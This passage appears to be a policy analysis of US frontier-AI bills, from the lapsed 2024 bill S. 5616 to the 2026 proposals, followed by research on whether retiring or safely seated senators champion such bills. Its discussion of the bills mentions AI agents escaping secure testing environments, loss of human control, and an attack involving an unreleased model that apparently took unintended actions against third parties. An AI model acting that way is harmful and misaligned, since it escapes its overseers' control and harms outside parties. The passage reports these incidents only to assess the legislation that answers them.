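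Companies are arranging more of the checking themselves. Those that signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role that would leave for government testing. The auditors may be better funded than CAISSI, but the companies will be paying them, and no auditor will have the power to prohibit a release.

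## The bill's fate and the federal proposals that followed

Congress never created the Office, because neither chamber voted on S. 5616. The senators had first asked the Senate's AI working group to include their ideas in a larger package. The group left those ideas out, and the sponsors then introduced their own bill.

### From the working group's report to the end of the Congress

The working group released its report in May 2024, a month after the letter. It recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. It left legislation to the Senate's existing committees. Roll Call found one mention of existential risks in the report and its accompanying material, a note that some participants in a briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm and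 that others were more optimistic.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the way the group worked. It held nine forums closed to the press and public, gave technology executives unusual access to senators, and never published a full record. They had objected to the plan in a 2023 letter to Schumer. Secrecy may well have weakened public pressure for a law, but it doesn't explain why the report passed over extreme risks, since Casagrande had told one of the forums about his firm's tests of what chatbots knew about biological weapons.

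Opposition from parts of the industry is a more likely reason. Roll Call reported that up to 100 IBM executives travelled to Washington in June 2024 to meet lawmakers. IBM had spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress on AI and other issues the year before. It wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm, and it opposed licences and a federal overseer for advanced models.

In June, Romney said his proposal was unlikely to become law in 2024 "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year. The sponsors introduced a bill six months later, on December 19, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, then chaired by Maria Cantwell (Democrat, Washington). A committee normally holds a hearing on a bill and then a markup, where members amend it and vote on it, but this one had only 15 days, including Christmas, before the Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

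In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group, wrote that the bill came "too late for passage" but gave the next Congress a blueprint. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "a bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress" in the statement that MacKenzie published. Both groups campaign for rules of this kind, so their praise is poor evidence of wider support for the bill.

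The Center for AI Policy also said the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation". That assessment is too generous, given how long a review could have delayed a release. The group's claim that this was the first federal bill to establish robust oversight of frontier AI is more plausible, since Hawley and Blumenthal had published only a framework by then.

Nobody appears to have reintroduced S. 5616. Romney had left the Senate, and Republicans now controlled both chambers and the White House. The largest vote on AI policy in 2025 concerned state laws. In July, senators voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The vote left states free to regulate AI but gave the federal government no new power to do so.

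### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal turned their framework into the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in 2025. The act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In the House, Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026.

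Most of the other proposals came after that summer's AI incidents. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota) discussed a joint draft. Cantwell, by then the committee's senior Democrat, published her own framework on October 7. On November 10, Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat, New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (Republican, New York) introduced the American AI Security Act.

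Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) and Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat, California) introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

| Proposal | Risks covered | Trigger | Duty before release | Who decides, and power to stop | Effect on state law | Status, early December 2026 |
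|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear, radiological | Over 10^26 training operations, with conditions on purpose and US access | Run the Office's test and notify the Office | Under Secretary of Commerce may prohibit release | None stated | Died January 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Loss of control and use as a weapon, among others | Compute threshold | Submit the model for government testing | Department of Energy; no release without taking part | None reported | Introduced 2025; not passed |
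| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Catastrophic risk | Over 10^26 training operations; more duties for big spenders | Transparency reports; safety framework and yearly audit for larger developers | Commerce Secretary may issue emergency orders | Bars new state duties in three areas | Introduced July 2026; Trahan has revised it |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The most serious risks | Unsettled | Show reasonable precautions if asked | Commerce Secretary, with a role for federal courts | Blocks some state laws | Talks stalled; no agreed bill |
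| Cantwell framework | The five in S. 5616, loss of control, automated improvement, escaping agents | Potential for catastrophic harm | Pass an independent audit against federal standards | Auditors; no release without a pass | None reported | Outline only |
| Gottheimer–Lawler | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | Foundation models covered by Commerce rules | Give the NSA access for 30 days, or 60 if extended | NSA; release generally depends on following its recommendations | None reported | Introduced November 2026 |
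| SAFE AI Act | Serious dangers, including runaway self-improvement | Frontier models | Pass tests by government evaluators | Commerce Secretary may block release or order an emergency halt | Keeps stronger state laws | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Dangers from advanced models | Advanced models | Obtain approval | New Commerce regulator may refuse approval | Keeps stronger state laws | Introduced December 2026 |

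### How they differ from the 2024 bill

Most of the later proposals cover more than weapons. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same five risks as S. 5616 and adds loss of human control, automated improvement and agents that escape secure testing environments. Hawley and Blumenthal had included loss of control in 2025. In September 2026 they wrote that recent hacking by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

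The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would let the federal testing center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) concludes that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft does not require such limits, so a reluctant administration could choose not to impose them.

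The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but adds requirements based on company size. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, which is clearer than the undefined "total quantity" in S. 5616. Every developer above the threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, developers that had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, register and undergo an annual independent audit.

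A small firm that fine-tuned a large open-weight model would therefore escape the most expensive duties, which S. 5616 would apparently have imposed on it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Obernolte's office presented this as a way to spare smaller innovators. But the company-size test only adds duties for developers already above the compute threshold. A rich company with a dangerous model just below 10^26 operations would still have no duties under the act, so, like the 2024 bill, the act could miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

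#### Review before release

The Gottheimer–Lawler proposal came closest to the procedure in S. 5616. It would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The proposal thus settles whether a developer must wait for the review, which S. 5616 left open.

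A shorter review would also reduce the workload. A 30-day review of Anthropic's releases between June and September 2026 would have left at most three cases open at once, compared with four under the 90 days in S. 5616. Extensions would increase these numbers. But the NSA would have less time for each model, and nobody has shown that 30 days is enough for a serious test of biological risk. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

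Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before release, bringing back the licence that Romney and his colleagues had dropped. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing practice. However, the president's June 2026 order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk notes. A company that wants good relations with the White House may feel it has little choice but to cooperate, though it could not face a penalty under the order for refusing.

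The proposals also differ on who does the testing. Schiff and Trahan would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could learn more about a model than they could from the developer's own test results. This would require far more staff than the 50 specialists in S. 5616.

#### The power to stop a model

S. 5616 would have kept the decision to prohibit a release within the Commerce Department. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar negotiators considered involving federal courts when the government wanted to block a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Companies could also have challenged a decision in those courts. Involving a judge would protect developers from arbitrary or political orders, but the government would have to explain technical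 evidence, some of it secret, to someone without scientific training.

Anthropic proposed a similar role for the courts in a draft bill shared privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

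This is more precise than S. 5616, which set no minimum harm, but it is probably too demanding. Even the laboratory trial of novices was inconclusive, so the department would struggle to prove a billion-dollar risk from a model that nobody outside the company had used. Anthropic would be subject to the rule and has an interest in a high threshold, though its draft would also require it to accept outside evaluators and report serious incidents.

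#### Models used inside a company

Two of the later proposals would cover unreleased models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which the 2024 bill's review would have missed. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The word "imminent" would limit this power to emergencies. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company used a model internally, even without an emergency. It would also make developers liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face could presumably have sued. IBM had offered liability as an alternative to oversight in 2024, but this draft includes both.

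A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, misses the case its drafters had in mind. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas; not the Senator Moran who sponsored S. 5616) introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Companies would have to be able to shut down their largest systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, 20 times the maximum fine in S. 5616.

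But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so it seems to fall outside the bill on both counts.

#### State law

Whether a federal law should override state AI laws, known as preemption, barely arose as an issue in 2024, when few states had rules for frontier models, but it was central by 2026. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have overridden state rules on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act narrowed this to a ban on "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

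In November Trahan went further, proposing to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules and keep those that protect people more. Lau and colleagues add that her new version would extend incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by early December, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two were still talking.

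Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Maloy, also wanted Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards. That is a good sign for the bill's prospects, because support for state authority gives some Republicans their own reason to resist preemption.

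### Descent and resemblance

So far, the evidence does not show that any of these proposals came from S. 5616. Their sponsors have not publicly credited the bill, and none of the bill's five sponsors leads any of the later proposals in the table. The proposals do resemble the bill, but most of the similarities have a simpler explanation.

Hawley and Blumenthal built on their own 2023 framework, which predates Romney's. The FRONTIER Act developed from its sponsors' June draft. Its 10^26 threshold matches the one in S. 5616, but Biden's executive order had already used that figure. Anthropic's draft borrows wording from California's AI laws. Several bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, as S. 5616 did, but the federal government's AI testers already work there.

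The Gottheimer–Lawler bill looks more like a mandatory version of Trump's June order than a revival of S. 5616, the 2024 bill. Its procedure is closer to that of the order, which also allows up to 30 days for review and gives a leading role to the NSA, and Gottheimer was arguing in November that such reviews should be compulsory. Still, of the later proposals, it is the easiest to see as a successor to S. 5616, because both bills have a list of weapon risks, a fixed review period and a default in favour of release.

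Cantwell chaired the committee to which the Senate sent S. 5616, and her framework contains all five of the bill's risks. But she presents many of her principles as ones she has promoted for years, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were a standard grouping in security policy long before 2024. Her staff may have drawn on the bill, but showing that would take a statement from one of them or wording copied from the bill. The Center for AI Policy had hoped S. 5616 would serve as a blueprint, and later drafters quite possibly read it, but so far nobody has documented even that modest influence.

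### Why the talks stalled in autumn 2026

In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce legislation within a week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A day after the report, Gold's next article, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

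The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof that a company was meeting it and sent government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, and much of the bill's effect would have depended on that definition. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without harming the country's position in the AI race.

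The negotiators also had to settle how much power the government would have to block a model, and whether states would lose theirs. The section on federal courts would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. Democrats had little reason to give up existing state laws for a federal duty that had not yet been defined. It isn't clear which disagreement mattered most, and the negotiators themselves may not agree.

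President Trump's comments gave senators less reason to compromise. On September 14, he said existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules. He also called fears of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Solender. A Republican senator who made concessions would have risked angering him for a bill he could veto. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election.

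Other senators tried to bypass the talks. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on S. 2938. Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, all Democrats, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. John Kennedy (Republican, Louisiana) planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill immediately if nobody objects. His bill would require a kill switch but let the companies control it. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that anything broader "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it.

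By September 29 the main talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the committee would not act before the election, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of a bipartisan agreement. That same day he blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board with 45-day access to models. Democrats may also have had less reason to hurry as the election approached, since they could expect better terms if they won. This is a guess, but it fits with Cantwell publishing a framework eight days after the talks stalled that made stricter demands than the draft, including an independent audit before any release.

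### What a Democratic Congress can do

The election gave Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Cantwell will probably chair the Commerce Committee again from January 2027, with Cruz as its senior Republican. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on December 1, and he has promised through a spokeswoman to "hit the ground running in January" on AI. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question covered both topics, so the result doesn't show how many voters wanted limits on frontier models.

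Controlling the agenda is not enough to pass most bills. Senators can delay them indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster, unless 60 vote to end debate. If all 56 Democrats supported a bill, they would need four Republicans. Hawley and Kennedy have pushed for action on AI, and Jerry Moran, who sponsored S. 5616, is still in the Senate. Those three would bring the total to 59, one short. Even that count is optimistic, because a senator who wants companies to control their own kill switch may well vote against a licence.

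Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably attainable but doubts that Congress could override a veto without weakening the rules until they are of little use.

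He suggests starting with measures that both parties already favor. His examples are requiring companies to protect their models' parameters from theft by foreign governments before training more powerful models, tightening export controls, protecting whistleblowers and requiring reports of serious incidents. S. 5616 contained versions of the first two in its security standards and know-your-customer rules. Those parts of the plan now have a better chance than the review that the senators considered its core, because they can appeal to members who distrust China more than they distrust AI companies.

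Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. A president is less willing to veto such a bill over one section. But negotiators from both parties and both chambers have to agree on the text, and they often drop a contentious section to save the rest. A short rule on protecting parameters would probably survive these negotiations more easily than a new licensing agency.

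Members of the majority also have to agree among themselves. John Hickenlooper (Democrat, Colorado) wants a select committee to combine the Senate's work on AI, but Cruz said that taking the subject away from the existing committees "makes no sense". Incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. AI bills are currently scattered across committees, with the Kill Switch Act before House Homeland Security and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill before Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. A new committee might combine such bills, but it would first need members, staff and a settled remit.

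State laws may give Democrats their best bargaining position. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, and companies that dislike federal rules may still prefer them to 50 sets of state rules. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, has put that choice to the industry directly. He has accepted that federal rules could displace state ones if Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a federal law that stopped states from going further. If most Democrats insist on letting states go further, they will have less to offer the companies and Republicans who want one national rule.

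Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, just as S. 5616 did. Lieu still hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with only a month left, but unlike Romney, he will still be in the Senate to reintroduce his bill. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its duties would begin 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027 and Trump signed it that month, those duties would not take effect until September 2028.

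## How retirement or a safe seat could change a senator's costs

None of these bills can pass unless some legislators spend time and political support on them. Romney had announced his retirement before he released the framework, which suggests the theory that senators champion limits on AI when the next election can do them little or no harm. Political scientists have tested the general idea for decades. They have found little sign that legislators vote differently once they are no longer seeking reelection, and some evidence that they introduce fewer bills.

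### What a legislator risks

The theory builds on David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), which explains much of what members of Congress do by treating them as "single-minded seekers of reelection" (quoted in Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen, *Congress*, 2012). This is a simplification, since members also care about policy, but they can't pursue it in Congress if they lose their seats.

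According to Mayhew, members of Congress work for re-election in three ways (summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, 2013). They advertise to make their names familiar, with little or no mention of issues. They claim credit for things they obtained for their districts, such as a dam or post office. And they take positions, publicly supporting views that voters like, often in vague terms.

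Sponsors of a bill like S. 5616 could claim little credit for it. If the Office stopped a dangerous model, voters would see nothing because the attack would never happen, and no state would gain a road or a building. Championing such a bill is therefore mostly position taking, and how much it hurts a sponsor politically depends on who dislikes the position.

Voters can support an opponent at the general election, donors can stop giving or fund someone else's campaign, and a rival can challenge the senator for the party's nomination in the primary. Party leaders can withhold committee seats, campaign funds and help with a member's favourite bills, all rewards listed in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025). Mayhew thought leaders rarely used such pressure. *Mr. Mayhew, Meet Mr. DeLay* (Abramowitz 2002) quotes his view that the best thing a party could do for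 its members was to leave them alone. Tom DeLay, named in the title, was a House Republican leader known for enforcing discipline. Few senators today would describe their leaders as Mayhew did.

Championing and negotiating an AI bill also take time that a senator could spend on farm policy or fundraising.

The whole decision fits in one line. A senator should champion a bill when

*pV* + *R* > *C* + *T*

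where *V* is how much she values the law, *p* is how far her effort raises its chance of passing, *R* is the political reward for supporting it, *C* is the cost that voters, donors, challengers and leaders can impose, and *T* is the value of her time. The theory about retirement concerns *C*, but retirement also changes *p* and *R*.

Suppose a law is worth 100 invented units to a senator and her effort raises its chances by five percentage points, so *pV* is 5. She also expects a reward of 2, a political cost of 6 and a time cost of 3. Her total benefit of 7 is less than her total cost of 9, so she leaves the bill alone. Retirement removes the reward and cuts the political cost to 1, which lowers her total cost to 4. If she keeps her influence, her benefit is 5 and she takes up the bill. If her influence falls and she can add only two points to its chances, her benefit is 2 and she still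 leaves it alone.

### Three ways to lower the cost

Retirement should free a senator from voters, donors and primary challengers, and may also free her from party leaders. Jenkins, Crespin and Carson (2003), in *Parties as Procedural Coalitions in Congress*, argue that retiring House members are no longer susceptible to party pressure because leaders have lost the "carrots" and "sticks" they used to apply it. If so, a senator's behaviour should change after she decides to leave, mainly on issues where her voters, donors or party had held her back. A senator who was already working on AI before deciding to retire would be poor evidence for the theory.

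A retiring senator would still face some consequences. *Horizon problems in Congress?*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that retiring politicians restrain themselves because local residents resent opportunism and prospective employers punish it. Sponsoring strict AI rules might hurt a senator who hoped to join a technology company's board more after retirement than before it.

A safe seat gives narrower protection than retirement. A senator in a safe seat can lose some votes at the general election and still win, but she can also face a primary challenger, who may have more reason to run because the winner of the primary will almost certainly take the seat. Richard Lugar of Indiana had no Democratic opponent in 2006 and lost the Republican primary in 2012. Tarkenton (2021) notes in *Assessing U.S. Senators' Response to a Competitive Primary Challenge* that commentators often claim that facing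 a primary makes legislators vote in a more partisan way. If that is right, a safe senator should be freer to annoy the other party's voters than to cooperate with its senators, and the safety of her seat would do little to explain her support for a bipartisan bill.

A senator early in a six-year term still has to face voters, donors and challengers, but voters have several years to forget what she did. Donors and challengers will probably remember more, since they can pay someone to search her record. The same senator is therefore likely to take more risks at the start of a term than near the election.

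| Situation | Costs that should fall | Costs that remain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | Voters, donors, primary challengers, perhaps party leaders | Time, reputation, future employment | Behaviour changes after the decision to leave |
| Safe seat | General-election voters | Primary challengers, donors, party leaders, time | More risks throughout the career, but few that offend the senator's own party |
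| Distant election | Voters who forget | Donors, challengers and leaders who don't; time | More risks early in each term than late |

### Why lower costs may not produce a champion

Retirement makes it harder for a senator to pass bills. Senators often trade help on one bill for help on another, and a colleague has less reason to help someone who won't be there to return the favour. A retiring senator also can't reintroduce a bill that lapses. In the formula, *p* falls along with *C*, and a senator who cares only about changing the law might sensibly leave the work to someone with more time left in office.

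Sponsoring a bill that won't pass also carries little political risk for almost any senator. The bill will impose no rules on companies, so they have little reason to spend money punishing its sponsor. The five senators introduced S. 5616 too late for it to pass. Even a senator in a competitive seat could have sponsored it at little risk, so low risk can't explain why these five did and others did not. Retirement or a safe seat is a better explanation for why a senator takes the later steps in championing a bill, such as forcing a vote, refusing a weak compromise or blocking a party leader's preferred bill, because those steps make enemies.

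The theory also assumes that limits on AI are unpopular with people a senator depends on for re-election. If most voters in a state want the limits, a senator facing re-election gains by proposing them, and retirement removes that reward. Before asking whether a retiring senator was brave, one has to show that taking the same position would have hurt a colleague politically.

### Voting in a last term

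Most of the research concerns votes on bills, because Congress records every member's vote and researchers can easily compare votes over time. Political scientists call it "shirking" when a member departs from what constituents want, even on principle. A retiring senator who defied her donors to support AI rules could count as a shirker if her voters also opposed the rules.

Lott and Bronars (1993), in *Time Series Evidence on Shirking in the U.S. House of Representatives*, followed House members' voting from 1975 to 1990. They found that individual members voted very consistently over time, with no economically significant change in their last terms. The largest changes were among members who ran again and lost. Voters may have punished those members for changing, or members who expected to lose may have changed their positions to try to keep their seats.

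In a 2000 study with a new research design, Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders found the opposite, that House members did shift ideologically when they were leaving. In *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress* (2004), Carson, Crespin and colleagues re-estimated the 2000 model with an adjustment for each two-year Congress, and the result disappeared. The adjustment matters because all members' voting may shift more in some Congresses than in others. If many members happen to retire during a Congress with a large general shift, that shift can look like an effect of retirement.

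Rothenberg and Sanders replied that the effect survived a proper adjustment, but they had combined retiring members with those leaving to run for statewide office. Crespin, Carson and Jenkins separated the two groups again in *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress Redux*, using 998 observations from the Congresses of 1991 to 1996. Retirement was associated with an extra change in voting of 0.017 (standard error 0.012), and running for statewide office with one of 0.028 (standard error 0.014). Voting differed by 0.047 between the first and last of these Congresses, nearly three times the estimate for retirement.

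Crespin and colleagues concluded that the evidence of shirking was "far more limited" than Rothenberg and Sanders had suggested. Only the result for members seeking statewide office was statistically significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction (p = 0.026, against 0.078 for retirees). The difference between the two groups is also small enough to be due to chance. Still, the theory implies that members who no longer face voters should change most, and the larger estimate was for members about to face a bigger electorate, who may have been adjusting their positions to suit it.

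Studies of retirement are also hard to interpret because members often choose to retire when they expect to do badly at the next election, as Brookings' *Why are junior members retiring from Congress* points out. A retiring member's unusual votes might have caused her electoral trouble, and so have come before her decision to leave. Studying term limits reduces this problem because the law forces successful legislators out too.

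Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, compared legislators' final terms under term limits with their earlier terms in 14 states, adjusting for changes among colleagues in the same chamber who could still run again. In their final terms, legislators' voting became more extreme by 0.02 on a scale where the average was 0.63, and neither party moved noticeably left or right. Interest groups' ratings of legislators also changed little. In areas such as business, guns and the environment, most estimated changes were no more than one point on a 100-point scale.

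One explanation is that legislators mostly vote for what they already believe. Matsusaka calls this a selection theory, because voters choose someone who shares their views. In an accountability theory, legislators follow voters' wishes because they fear losing. He tested both theories with 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that citizens later challenged in referendums, which showed what each district wanted. Legislators agreed with the majority of their district 66% of the time. When their ideology conflicted with the district's preference, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. Legislators barred by term limits from running again were no less likely than the others to agree with their districts.

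He measured ideology from legislators' past votes, which may already reflect pressure from voters and parties. But his finding fits older evidence from the U.S. Senate itself. In *How Do Senators Vote?*, Levitt (1996) estimated that senators' own ideology mattered most in their decisions, while voters' preferences received only a quarter of the weight and the party line had some influence. If so, retirement would free senators from a fairly weak constraint, and most would keep voting as before.

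There is more evidence that members change their behavior in lame-duck sessions, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. Research reviewed by the Mercatus Center found that House members were less likely to vote in these sessions and more likely to vote against their party leaders' ideological wishes. Some of the difference may come from the subjects of the votes, because Congress tends to leave its most important and controversial votes until the end of the year. The sponsors introduced S. 5616 in a lame-duck session.

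### Sponsoring bills in a last term

Results about bill sponsorship are more relevant than results about voting to the question of who will champion limits on AI, because sponsoring a bill is voluntary, while members must either vote or stay away each time the chamber votes. Fouirnaies and Hall collected about 780,000 state bills and found that legislators did less of several kinds of work in their final terms.

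| Activity | Average | Change in a final term | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes missed | About 10% | Up 2.7 percentage points | Up 27% |
| Bills sponsored | 27.3 | Down 1.6 | Down 6% |
| Committee activity score | 3.84 | Down 0.31 | Down 8% |

The fall in sponsorship is the least certain of these results, with a 95% interval from about 3.1 to 0.1 fewer bills. When Fouirnaies and Hall allowed for separate trends in each party, the estimate shrank to 1.3 fewer bills and the interval just included zero. On an index combining all three activities, they found a clear decline whichever comparison group they used, though its size ranged from 0.09 to 0.41 standard deviations. The decline was larger under lifetime term limits, which bar legislators from ever returning to the same office.

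Some of the decline may reflect a loss of influence rather than interest. Fouirnaies and Hall acknowledge that a majority party might give committee seats to junior members who can use them at the next election. That possibility weakens the theory, because a departing senator with strong views on AI might be free to express them but have a worse committee position for acting on them.

A smaller study in the Arkansas Senate found no detectable effect from removing re-election incentives. Senators there draw lots for the length of their terms, which affects how many terms each may serve. Titiunik and Feher (2018) used this lottery in *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives* to compare senators on bills introduced, passed and cosponsored, resolutions, and abstentions. On all five measures, any differences could have been due to chance. Random assignment makes the comparison fair,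 but a study this small could easily miss a 6% fall in sponsorship.

Neither study suggests that leaving office makes legislators sponsor more bills. But both counted bills without measuring how controversial they were, so a senator who dropped ten minor bills to concentrate on AI would appear less productive even if retirement had made her more ambitious. Fouirnaies and Hall also warn that their ideological tests would miss shifts by legislators who moved in different directions according to their personal preferences. Romney's work on AI could be such a shift. A better test would compare how many of a senator's bills upset her own donors or party leaders before and after she decided to retire.

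### Safe seats and the reward for sponsoring

The evidence that safe seats change behaviour is weak too. Matsusaka found that legislators from competitive districts, as measured by the winner's margin at the previous election, were no more likely to vote with local opinion than those from safe ones. Crespin and colleagues included a measure of "electoral slack", presumably the room a member had to lose votes. They estimated its effect on changes in voting at 0.007, with a standard error about twice as large, so the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

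A safe seat may matter little because a single vote rarely loses a legislator much support. Matsusaka cites several studies in which legislators did lose support after voting against their constituents, but too little to give them a strong incentive to vote with them. If a senator in a competitive seat would lose only a little support, a safe seat can't offer much extra protection. The loss could be larger after an unusually prominent vote, or if a position brings in large amounts of outside money, so the industry's campaign spending in 2026 matters to this argument.

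Evidence on bill sponsorship from New Zealand points the opposite way from the theory. New Zealand's parliament draws lots to decide which members may propose their own bills, so researchers can compare members who won the draw with those who did not. PoliSciData's *Drawing Stripes* describes a study in which voters thought better of electorally vulnerable members whose bills were drawn, when the bills matched the voters' interests or party loyalty. Vulnerable members therefore had a good reason to propose bills even though these had little chance of passing, while safe members had less need of the approval.

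The reward is probably smaller in the U.S. Senate. Senators can introduce any number of bills, so each one attracts less attention than a New Zealand bill chosen by lottery. But the New Zealand result makes it risky to assume that sponsoring a bill is a sacrifice. A senator might introduce an AI bill because their race is close, especially if voters in their state are worried about AI.

### Distance from the next election

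State senators in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas receive two-year or four-year terms at random after redistricting, so chance determines how soon they must run again. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, found that those with two-year terms abstained more often, introduced fewer bills, and raised and spent significantly more money, but did not seem more responsive to their constituents.

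Pomirchy (2023), in *Electoral Proximity and Issue-Specific Responsiveness*, added Florida and compared more than 2,000 votes with surveys of what constituents wanted on each issue. He found no statistically significant difference in responsiveness between senators with shorter and longer terms. Together, these results count against the idea that legislators take more risks when voters have time to forget. A distant election seems to help mainly by giving senators who aren't campaigning more time for legislation.

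Legislators introduce fewer bills when an election is near, and apparently also when they will never face another one. Campaigning takes up their time before an election, and legislators who won't face another election have less to gain from a reputation for hard work. The most active sponsors should therefore be those who plan to stay but have no campaign to run this year.

U.S. senators may respond differently from state legislators, because they serve six-year terms and voters know far more about them. State legislative elections attract little attention, whereas a senator's vote on AI in her first year could still appear in an advertisement five years later. But if the state results apply to senators too, a senator with several years left is better placed than a retiring one to champion a bill like S. 5616. She has time to negotiate, colleagues have reason to trade favours with her, and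 she can reintroduce the bill in the next Congress if it lapses.

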